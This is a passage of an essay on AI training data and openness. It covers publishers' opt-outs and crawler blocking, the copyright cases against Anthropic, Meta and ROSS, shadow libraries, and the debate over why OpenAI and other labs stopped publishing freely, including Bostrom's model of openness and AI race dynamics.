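Common Crawl had by then started a public list of publishers that have opted out. In September 2025 it explained that many people who download its data did not know about the legal notices it had received. The list is not binding on those users. In its letter of April 2026, the News Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to remove old articles from the archive on request and to forbid AI training in its terms of use. The current terms allow training and make users cover Common Crawl's losses if it leads to a legal claim. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against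 Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) counted 20 publishers behind the letter that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*. If Common Crawl agreed to ban AI training, it would have to give up a principle it shares with free software, that people who give something away should not restrict what others use it for.

A second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026. Its lawyers rejected the whole arrangement, arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Tobitt reported that Skrenta declined to comment on the letter but told a Common Crawl forum that the organisation was helping to develop standards for site owners to state their preferences about AI.

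Some long-standing advocates of the open web now also think the old defaults have failed. Lisa Macpherson works at Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns for an open internet, and Anna Tumadóttir works at Creative Commons, which publishes licences for sharing creative work. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons* (October 2026), they wrote that site owners used to supply content in exchange for acknowledgement and visitors, and that this bargain has broken down. They criticise technology companies that ignore owners' access signals or disguise their crawlers. They are just as worried about owners blocking crawlers in response, because this is making the web measurably less open, and the most valuable material, usually written by people, is the most likely to disappear from public view.

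## How have the people whose work was copied responded?

AI developers copied the work of many people who had long argued for a free and open web, and these people disagree about whether that was wrong. Some defend scraping and look to other laws for protection. Others think the developers misunderstood what openness allowed. Meanwhile, many website owners, especially leading news publishers, now block crawlers or try to charge them for access, and authors and publishers have filed dozens of lawsuits.

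### Defenders of scraping

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who has campaigned against stricter copyright for decades, defends scraping in Pluralistic's *How To Think About Scraping*, an essay he wrote during the Hollywood strikes of 2023. He begins with scrapers most readers will approve of. The Internet Archive has ignored robots.txt on news sites since 2017 so that people can tell when a publisher quietly rewrites an article. In Austria, the programmer Mario Zechner collected supermarket prices and used them to show how large chains misled shoppers. Doctorow thinks Zechner should keep scraping even if this hurts the chains and they object. He defends training on the same grounds, citing a human rights group that used a language model, which had to be trained on scraped text, to estimate which side committed each killing in Colombia's civil war.

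Doctorow does not defend everything that scrapers do. He wants privacy law to deal with Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs to sell face recognition to police forces, and labour law to deal with film studios that hoped to replace writers with chatbots. He distrusts copyright because large studios and publishers end up holding it. Over forty years legislators made copyright longer and broader, yet the share of income that reached creative workers fell, because companies large enough to dictate a contract can demand any new right along with the old ones.

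This is a good argument for screenwriters, who have a union and were on strike for limits on AI. It is less useful to novelists and bloggers, because they have no employer to strike against and American antitrust law generally stops freelancers from agreeing on prices.

Molly White's *Wait, not like that* discusses people who chose to give their work away and then dislike how it is used, such as a Wikipedia editor who finds her article on sale as an e-book, or a programmer who sees a technology giant profit from free code and contribute nothing. Their first impulse is to tighten the licence. White, herself a Wikipedia editor, thinks that would destroy what they set out to build, because no licence can forbid every unwelcome use and still leave the work free. An author who wants to approve each use needs ordinary copyright, and then only people with the time and money to negotiate can reuse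 anything. This applies the reasoning behind Freedom 0 to articles and photographs. White adds that AI companies already train on works with all rights reserved, so a stricter licence may not keep them out.

White worries that AI companies will weaken the projects they depend on. If a chatbot answers from Wikipedia without naming it, readers have no reason to visit, and some of those readers would have become editors or donors. She wants AI companies to give credit and pay for the traffic they cause, under agreements that communities negotiate collectively. Unlike the conditions she argues against, these cover how a company collects the material and what it gives back, and they leave people free to learn from the material however they like.

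The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also defends scraping as a matter of liberty. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Matt Perault (2026) argues that people should be free to read, analyse and build on information they can lawfully access. He notes that American courts have long limited what publishers can forbid. In the early twentieth century the Supreme Court refused to let a publisher fix a book's resale price by printing a notice inside it. More recently a court refused to let the social network X use its terms of service to control who collected public posts. Perault accepts that developers should not get around paywalls. His main practical point is that startups, unlike large companies, cannot afford licensing deals and lawyers.

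The firm has a financial interest in the answer because it has invested in AI developers, including OpenAI, Mistral and xAI, and free training data makes those investments worth more. In 2023 it told the US Copyright Office that investors had committed billions of dollars on the expectation that training was lawful. The point about startups may still be right, but the argument is weaker where it relies on the word "learn". Perault defines the freedom to learn as something people have, then extends it to the training of models, and the publishers dispute that the two are alike.

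### The meaning of "publicly available"

Developers often say that they train on "publicly available" data. Matthew Butterick, in *AI scraping & "publicly available web data"*, complains that the phrase makes people think of pages that authors chose to publish, when it covers every byte that a crawler can reach. Butterick is a writer, programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several suits against AI companies. His own book is on the public web because Anna's Archive, a search engine for shadow libraries, links to copies that he never authorised. He can't use robots.txt to keep crawlers away from copies on other people's sites, and on his own site he would have to keep adding new crawlers to the file.

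Butterick also rejects the common compromise that a model may learn from a text but not plagiarise it. He earns money when people visit his website, and a chatbot that restated his advice in different words could take those visitors away without plagiarising him.

In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog object on behalf of people who may have no copyright to assert. They argue that scrapers treat whatever the public can see as "free for the taking". Privacy law in many countries rests on rules such as asking for consent, collecting data only for a stated purpose and letting people have it deleted. A company that scrapes millions of profiles for some future model breaks nearly all of these rules.

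Solove and Hartzog argue that scraping threatens people's privacy even when they posted the information themselves. Anyone could once look up a stranger, but the effort involved kept them from doing this for everybody. Automated collection removes that practical protection, and the US Supreme Court has accepted a privacy interest in some facts that are technically public, such as the record of where a car has travelled. Solove and Hartzog also point out that most scraping cases set one company against another, and judges rarely consider the people in the data. Some companies both use scraping and object to it. Meta hired a firm to scrape other sites and later sued it for scraping Meta's.

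Solove and Hartzog oppose a ban on scraping because they think it would cripple search engines, journalism and research. They would instead require a legitimate reason for scraping personal data, favour scraping in the public interest, and make websites responsible for keeping scrapers away from their users' data. This last duty is hard to reconcile with an open web, because the surest way for a site to comply is to put everything behind a login. Solove and Hartzog admit that any compromise will be unpleasant for both sides.

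Other critics prefer to rely on property law. Atkinson (2025) argues that a website is personal property, so a company that bypasses its barriers and diverts its visitors commits something like trespass, even if the server suffers no damage. The Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, fears the effects of such a rule. Its *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) warns that if a site's instructions to crawlers had the force of law, private owners could forbid people to collect facts that nobody can copyright. The Alliance was praising a decision by Sidney Stein, the federal judge in New York hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI. Stein held that robots.txt does not control access in the legal sense and compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign on an open lawn.

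Some programmers are willing to get around scraping blockers. Politico's *How to stop AI from eating the open Internet* (2025) describes an evening in San Francisco at which a few dozen of them watched demonstrations of how to do it. They wanted to keep public data accessible "in the spirit of the original Web".

### Withdrawing consent

Site owners began refusing AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023, after they saw from ChatGPT what developers could do with the copies. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and several dozen colleagues, used archived copies to track the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that supplied C4 and two other large training datasets. Within a year, site owners had fully closed about 5% of the text in C4 to AI crawlers. Among the most important and best-maintained sources in C4, the share was more than 28%. Terms of service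 restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4, so many owners had stated a refusal in their terms but not in robots.txt, the file that crawlers read.

These refusals apply only to future crawls. Anyone can still download C4, so a newspaper that started refusing crawlers in 2024 protected only its new articles, and only from crawlers that obey the refusal.

News publishers have gone furthest since then. In January 2026 the marketing-software company BuzzStream reported that 79% of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one crawler that collects training data. Cloudflare, which relays and protects the traffic of roughly a fifth of all websites, said in July 2025 that more than a million customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. Sites have traditionally let search engines crawl their pages in exchange for visitors. By Cloudflare's count, in June 2025 Google fetched about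 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI fetched about 1,700 and Anthropic about 73,000. Cloudflare sells blocking tools, and its method misses some visits that start in an app, but those missed visits are unlikely to explain differences this large.

Another reason to block crawlers is the cost of serving them. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*, crawlers make up half of all internet traffic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that site operators have seen a drastic rise in bots and mostly blame AI companies. Both sources also raise concerns about the response, because logins, paywalls and tolls keep out academics and archivists as well as AI companies, and academics are less able to pay.

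### Opt-outs, tolls and how crawlers treat them

Engineers and publishers have proposed several ways for site owners to express more detailed preferences than robots.txt allows. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group is developing a standard vocabulary for AI preferences, which would let a site accept search engines but decline training, for example. Perault supports this as long as compliance stays voluntary. Such refusals already have legal force in the European Union. A 2019 directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining, including commercial mining, unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and reservations for online material must be machine-readable. This makes European copyright partly an opt-out system, whereas American publishers insist that US copyright is not one.

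Other schemes let publishers ask for payment. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a payment system called Pay Per Crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns a price and a little-used web status code, 402 ("Payment Required"). The crawler receives the page only if it accepts the charge. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and others backed in September 2025, puts the terms in robots.txt instead. Publishers can ask for payment for each crawl or each time a model uses their work in an answer.

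Crawlers can ignore a price in a text file as easily as a refusal. TollBit, which has a stake in the matter because it sells crawlers paid access, found that the share of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites that violated robots.txt rose from about 3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% by the middle of 2025. Cloudflare's charge is harder to evade because its servers withhold the page from crawlers that don't pay, but this works only if Cloudflare can identify the crawler. In August 2025 it accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to reach sites that had refused it.

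Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* disputes that complaint, arguing that copying a whole site for a training set is very different from fetching one page because a user asked about it. Blind people use software that reads pages for them, and a rule against all automated intermediaries could block that software too. The distinction is sound, but site owners have little reason to welcome it, because a chatbot that fetches and summarises one page may deprive them of a visitor just as surely as one trained on that page.

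### Wikipedia, shared code and copyleft

Volunteer projects have the least money to spend on handling crawler traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of files in a month and cost it more than $5,000. In early 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso, whose server an AI crawler had overloaded, released Anubis, a tool that makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before a page loads. The delay is barely noticeable to a reader but adds up for a crawler requesting a million pages. Several large open-source projects, including the GNOME desktop, adopted Anubis even though it made the code they had spent years making easy to fetch slightly harder for everyone to reach.

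The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, wrote in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular articles, which the foundation can serve cheaply from copies stored near the reader, but crawlers also request obscure pages stored only in its central data centres. In October it reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed partly to AI answers. This gives some support to White's fear, but one year's fall in page views doesn't show that fewer people will edit.

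Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to reuse the text, so the Wikimedia Foundation does not try to stop AI companies from training on it. It asks heavy users to get the data through a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among its partners. The companies get a fast, reliable feed, and the foundation gets help with its costs. The foundation charges for delivering text that remains free to reuse, much as Stallman thought a programmer could charge for distributing free software.

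Creative Commons disappointed some of the artists who use its licences. According to White, it decided that the licences do not impose a blanket ban on AI training and that copyright law should permit it by default. It has since proposed "preference signals" that do not rely on copyright. A publisher could use them to ask for credit, a contribution, or for the resulting model to be open. White would like a way to enforce such requests, because she doubts AI companies will respond to polite ones.

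Programmers who chose copyleft licenses expected anyone who distributed software built on their code to pass on the freedoms they had received. A company that trains a closed model on that code and sells access does not appear to do so. A personal blog post by agamsingh9, in *AI Web Scrapers*, makes the common complaint that scraping has broken the mechanism that kept shared code shared. The post also states as settled law that putting code into a model's weights is not redistribution. No court has ruled that broadly, but a copyleft claim does face three obstacles.

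If training is fair use, the developer needs no permission and never has to accept the licence's conditions. Otherwise, the programmer must still show that the model, or the code it writes, counts as a work based on the original program. Two European trial courts reached different results on a related question in November 2025. A court in Munich held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, while the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy. Even if the programmer proves such a link to the original program, the usual GNU licence requires source code to be shared only when someone distributes the program, and a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can argue that it has distributed nothing.

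Butterick has tested part of this in court. In November 2022 he helped sue GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on behalf of programmers who said that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced their code without the notices their licences require. The judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed one, for breach of the licences, to proceed. Many free-software advocates are in an awkward position, because they have long wanted courts to read fair use broadly, and a broad reading would stop copyleft terms from applying to a trained model.

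### The Anthropic and Meta cases

Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the four factors that determine fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to books within days of each other. Both ruled for the developer on training, but their reasons are hard to reconcile.

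Andrea Bartz, a thriller writer, and two nonfiction authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, and that June he took at least five million books from the shadow library Library Genesis. Alsup found that Mann knew both collections were pirated. Anthropic added about two million more books from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* puts "steal" in quotation marks when it describes the company's emails, but in the order the word is Alsup's own.

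Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about pirated books, for legal reasons, though it kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He wrote to a few major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. The company then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

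Alsup judged each kind of copying separately. He ruled that training was "exceedingly transformative" and fair, and noted that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic only replaced each paper copy with a digital one that it did not pass on. Keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library was not fair. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a company trains on the copies and deletes them at once. But he said he need not decide the case on that rule, since Anthropic had kept books that it never meant to train on again.

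Facing a trial over the library, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), rejected objections that the sum was too small. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for some 482,000 books, of which authors and publishers had claimed 91%. The number of books is far below seven million because the pirated collections held many duplicates and the settlement covered only books with a timely US copyright registration. The settlement is the largest known recovery in an American copyright case, but it creates no precedent. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys and scans books, even used copies, owes their authors no further payment.

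Doctorow predicted in 2023 that AI companies would pay large settlements to hide how they had acquired their data, and that the law would not stop them from training. He was close, but in this case the details of how the data was acquired became public before the settlement was paid.

In the other case, the comedian Sarah Silverman, the novelist Junot Díaz and other authors sued Meta. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge* reports that Meta had negotiated with publishers over licences, but when the talks stalled in spring 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved the use of unlicensed copies. Staff had misgivings, and in messages the court unsealed, one engineer remarked that downloading pirated files from a company laptop did not feel right.

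In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta but made clear that he thought other authors could win. He was concerned about dilution, in which a model trained on novels can produce so many competing novels that demand for the originals falls, even if it never copies a line. He wrote, as quoted by Legal Newsline, that no other use has "anything near the potential to flood the market with competing works". Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because a teacher does not produce millions of competitors.

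The authors lost because they brought almost no evidence of dilution. They argued instead that Meta's model could repeat snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reports that Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay would harm the public interest. He left open a claim about Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks, where a program that downloads a file often uploads parts of it to others.

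The judges also differed on piracy. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of their later use in training, while Alsup treated Anthropic's downloads as a separate act that training could not excuse.

### Shadow libraries as suppliers

Anna's Archive advertises its collection to AI developers. It has offered fast access to its full holdings for donations in the tens of thousands of dollars, or in exchange for books it lacks. In January 2025 its anonymous operators wrote that nearly every major company building language models had contacted them. They said that most American companies backed away once they understood that the archive was illegal, but that it had given high-speed access to about 30 companies, many of them Chinese. Nobody outside the archive can check that figure, and the operators have a reason to make the archive seem essential, because in the same post they called for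 looser copyright law on national security grounds.

Court filings offer some support. Meta took books from LibGen and Anna's Archive. In January 2026, authors suing the chipmaker Nvidia alleged that its staff had written to Anna's Archive about fast access for training.

The operators of Anna's Archive say they want to preserve human knowledge and make it free to everyone, which is close to what Swartz demanded in 2008. But Swartz objected to one company scanning whole libraries for its own use. A shadow library that sells bulk access to the makers of closed models helps them do much the same, and uses the money to keep its free collection online.

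### The law in late 2026

An appeals court has since ruled against a developer. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments, which anyone may copy. To train it, ROSS paid contractors to write about 25,000 memos that matched questions to good and bad passages. The contractors based many questions on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for its database, Westlaw. On 29 September, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, because it served a very similar purpose and ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw.

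ROSS never showed a headnote to its customers, so the ruling counts against the idea that a developer is safe as long as its product doesn't reproduce its training material. It is uncertain how far the ruling reaches. The court stressed that ROSS's system did not generate text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says copyright lawyers expect to see its reasoning tested almost immediately. A newspaper can argue that a chatbot that answers questions about the news competes with it just as ROSS competed with Westlaw. A novelist whose book was one of millions copied would find that argument harder to make.

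Writers' groups disagree about the outcome. The Authors Guild wants courts to recognise the harm that a flood of machine-made work does to authors. The Authors Alliance thinks the Third Circuit went too far. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), it faults the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect a sentence when there are very few ways to express the idea. A headnote that closely follows a judge's statement of the law is plausibly such a sentence. A publisher that can own it gains some control over how others describe law that belongs to the public.

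In early November, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reported that American courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. The next major decision may come from Judge Stein in New York, whom OpenAI has asked to rule without a trial on suits brought by authors and news publishers. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training is fair use and calls this the most important chance yet to resolve the question. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, opposed OpenAI, telling Stein that a working market for training licences already exists and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against the company. It also argued that the Google Books ruling does not fit AI training, and that the Supreme Court undermined OpenAI's other precedents in 2023, when it ruled against the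 Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait based on another artist's photograph. Stein cannot simply disregard the Google Books ruling, because it came from an appeals court whose decisions his court must follow.

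## Why did AI researchers publish so freely, and why did leading labs stop?

AI researchers shared their own work about as freely as they copied other people's. For roughly two decades they put papers online for free, often before peer review, and increasingly they released their code as well. University scientists and staff at Google and Facebook all did this. The leading labs began to share less around 2019. In 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, its best model, without disclosing its size or training data.

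### The 2001 resignations

In October 2001 forty editors resigned from the board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal. Jordan (2001) circulated their reasons in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The journal charged universities $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and individuals $120. None of the money reached the authors, so they had little reason to accept a limit on who could read their papers. The editors, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) instead. Schölkopf (2021), one of JMLR's first editors, recalls in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf* that Leslie Kaelbling started it in 2000 to make papers free on the web.

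Holte (2001) defended the old journal in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation*, writing that authors could already give colleagues electronic copies of their papers. However, he dated the main improvements to the previous twelve months, when JMLR already existed. The publisher, Kluwer, called the journal's prestige "unequalled" in a reply printed in KDnuggets' *Kluwer on Machine Learning* (2001), and said the journal rejected more than 55% of submissions.

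Young scientists need publications that hiring committees respect, so reputation was a serious obstacle for a free journal. Gavaghan reported in *The future's bright, the future's online* that by resigning, the editors signalled to tenure committees that a paper in JMLR should count.

Much as Merton's norm of science would predict, the editors wanted their findings to reach everyone who could build on them, and they expected recognition rather than payment. The internet changed what they thought was reasonable. When articles circulated only on paper, publishers served scientists by printing and mailing them, but once anyone could download a file, the same subscriptions mainly kept readers out. The editors asked for little by the standards of internet openness. They wanted people to be able to read the papers, and they let authors keep the copyright.

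Preprint servers also began with scientists. Physicists already mailed drafts to colleagues before publication, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg set up arXiv in 1991 to speed this up. Machine-learning researchers adopted the practice in large numbers in the 2010s. Their field moved so fast that a paper could be out of date by the time a journal printed it, and an early posting date helped settle who had been first.

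By 2018 researchers were willing to punish people who broke the custom. When the publisher of *Nature* announced a subscription journal called *Nature Machine Intelligence*, researchers signed a pledge, hosted by Oregon State University, not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) relays a count of about 3,000 signatures by 15 May, mostly from academics. The signatories noted that virtually all the major outlets in their field charged neither readers nor authors. They also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors, because the fees were a barrier to scientists without grants. Asian Scientist noted that Yann LeCun of Facebook had signed, so the norm had supporters inside large companies too. The journal launched anyway in January 2019.

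### Code as a condition of credit

Programmers' culture had more influence on the sharing of code. In 2007 sixteen researchers, including LeCun, complained in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* that few people in the field published the software behind their papers (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007). They cited an informal survey of JMLR authors in which about a third said the system they had described was unavailable.

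Sonnenburg and colleagues made a partly scientific case. A paper often leaves out settings that affect the result, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment or compare two methods fairly. But they also reprinted the Open Source Initiative's ten criteria and referred readers to Eric Raymond for the advantages of open development. They explained that a program restricted to academic or non-commercial use does not qualify as open source, because the criteria forbid discrimination against any field of endeavour. This is the same principle as Freedom 0, and Merton's norm does not require it. They admitted that hard evidence favouring open over proprietary software was extremely difficult to find, and said they were arguing on "moral, ethical and social grounds".

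Their remedy relied more on researchers' ambition than on their belief in openness. Researchers had no standard way to cite a program, so someone who spent months polishing one got little credit for it. The sixteen proposed that JMLR review software and publish a short, citable article about each program. A researcher who had helped plan the scheme explained in Earning My Turns' *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007) that resources follow recognition and citation.

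Conferences later added pressure. In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asked authors to submit their code, and about three-quarters of accepted papers included it, up from about half the year before. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) calls today's AI research "simply unimaginable" without open-source software.

Companies joined in partly to attract researchers. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) explains that researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because papers and conference talks showed other employers what they could do. The most talented young researchers had the most to gain, so a company that wanted to hire them had a reason to publish even if it didn't care about the general good. Openness also let a company measure its work against outsiders', and giving away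 software could raise demand for something else it sold. These motives lasted only as long as publishing was worth more to the company than secrecy.

### OpenAI's founding promise

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The statement did not require publication or use the term "open source". The publication policy was less of a departure than OpenAI's name implied. Fortune (2015) noted that corporate labs also often shared their work in papers, though commercial interests guided what they studied.

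Altman went further in an interview published the same day. He told Steven Levy, the journalist who had written down the hacker ethic, that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but that it would "just be open source and useable by everyone". People who adapted it would not have to share their versions, as copyleft would require. Musk gave a political reason for openness: many AIs in many hands seemed safer than a few. When Levy asked about a "Dr. Evil" who might use the technology, Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor.

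Six days later the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that openness risks letting "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". The founders were worried about a Dr. Evil who would misuse AI. Alexander replied that Dr. Evil would have to control an AI to misuse it, and he doubted that anyone would be able to control the first superhuman systems without long preparation. He was more afraid of a "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first and doesn't think about safety. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race against Dr. Good, who spends years on testing. Alexander thought the best hope was for the most capable researchers to work with Dr. Good and keep a lead. If they published everything, Dr. Amoral could download it and switch the system on while they were still testing.

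His argument depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman too quickly for anyone to respond. He accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness has the benefit of preventing one owner from gaining too much power. He thought this benefit too small to justify risking extinction, which is irreversible, to prevent a monopoly that governments could break up.

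Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, and campaigned against big projects run in secret. If he is right about the scale, careless individuals who download AI are less of a threat, but careless governments and corporations are still a threat. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observed that people who worried about AI safety disagreed among themselves. Many of them also feared what a small group might do with advanced AI.

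### Sutskever's reply

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind lab, emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay. He warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous. He also asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, sent Musk his thoughts on the essay the same day.

Sutskever agreed with the hard-takeoff argument that, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK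 to not share the science". Musk replied that he agreed.

The public learned of this in two stages. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) responded by quoting Sutskever's email as proof that Musk had never thought the mission included open-sourcing the most advanced AI. The main text of its post cut the quotation off just before the words about recruitment. The 2026 case of *Musk v. Altman* made public the email chain reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026). The chain includes Hassabis's message linking to Alexander's essay, which confirms that the essay was "the article" Sutskever discussed.

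Sutskever's email mostly conceded Alexander's point. He wrote it 22 days after Altman had said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. A short email can't establish what every founder believed, but it shows that Musk and Sutskever had privately accepted a limit on openness that neither the founding statement nor the interview mentioned. It also undercuts Musk's later complaint about secrecy.

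The email also leaves out the political argument Altman and Musk had made to Levy, that openness would spread power. A lab does little to spread power if it shares its early results but keeps the most powerful system to itself.

OpenAI's promise of openness was useful for recruiting, even if OpenAI meant to end it. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, said that "borderline crazy" pay offers from other companies had put him off and pushed him toward OpenAI's mission. The promise could attract such researchers only because they already valued openness.

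### What Bostrom expected from openness

In an analysis that also appeared as a journal article in 2017, Bostrom asked whether this kind of sharing is good for the world. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing code and publishing ideas as soon as practicable.

Bostrom expected openness to have mostly good effects in the short term. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't limit anyone else's, so giving it away lets more people benefit at almost no cost. Over a longer period, a company that can't keep a discovery to itself may spend less on looking for the next one, but researchers who share also waste less effort repeating one another's work. Bostrom guessed that a single lab would probably speed up progress by choosing to be more open, but he could not tell whether a rule forcing every lab to be open would speed it up or slow it down.

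For the long term, he considered two problems: how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend (the control problem), and how to get the people who hold it to use it for the common good (the political problem). His main concern was that openness makes the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of safety work. A developer two years ahead can wait and still lead, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose its lead. Among many rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards. The same pressure applies if the safe version of a system runs more slowly than the unsafe one.

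A closer race also has a political benefit, because a small group is less likely to capture all the gains. But Bostrom doubted that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check, because developers who copy the same open design may end up with systems that share the same flaw.

Nor does openness always help the small developer. Bostrom illustrated this with a simple model. Building advanced AI takes *k* separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Someone who works alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability

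p = 1 − e^(−ry),

and finds all *k* with probability p^k. In a closed group of *n* people the probability for each idea is

q = 1 − e^(−rny),

so the group's chance of success is (q/p)^k times the loner's. With ry = 0.1 and a group of ten, p is about 0.095 and q about 0.63. The group is then 6.6 times as likely to find one missing idea, but roughly 290 times as likely to find three. If everyone publishes until only the last idea is missing, the large group's advantage shrinks from 290 to 6.6.

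Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. It also assumes that developers are held back by a lack of ideas. If they are held back by a lack of computing power instead, free ideas mostly help those who can afford more of it. That possibility matters for Altman's promise, because software that everyone may use doesn't spread power very far if only a few can afford to run or improve it.

Bostrom was much more favourable to sharing safety methods, which he considered almost unambiguously good. He also thought outside critics could be useful, because developers constantly find out whether their system works but get less feedback on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

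Like Sutskever, he considered a plan to publish early and close later. This might avoid the worst drawbacks, since early results would have spread anyway by the time advanced AI arrived. But he saw a problem that Sutskever had not mentioned. If a lab can stop publishing whenever it likes, its rivals and the public can't treat its openness as a credible commitment to share the benefits.

Bostrom's verdict on openness also depends on whose interests count. People alive today might gain a lot from faster progress, so openness is more attractive to someone who cares mainly about them. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about the risk of catastrophe, and Bostrom thought a closer race between AI developers looked bad overall from that perspective.

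### How OpenAI closed

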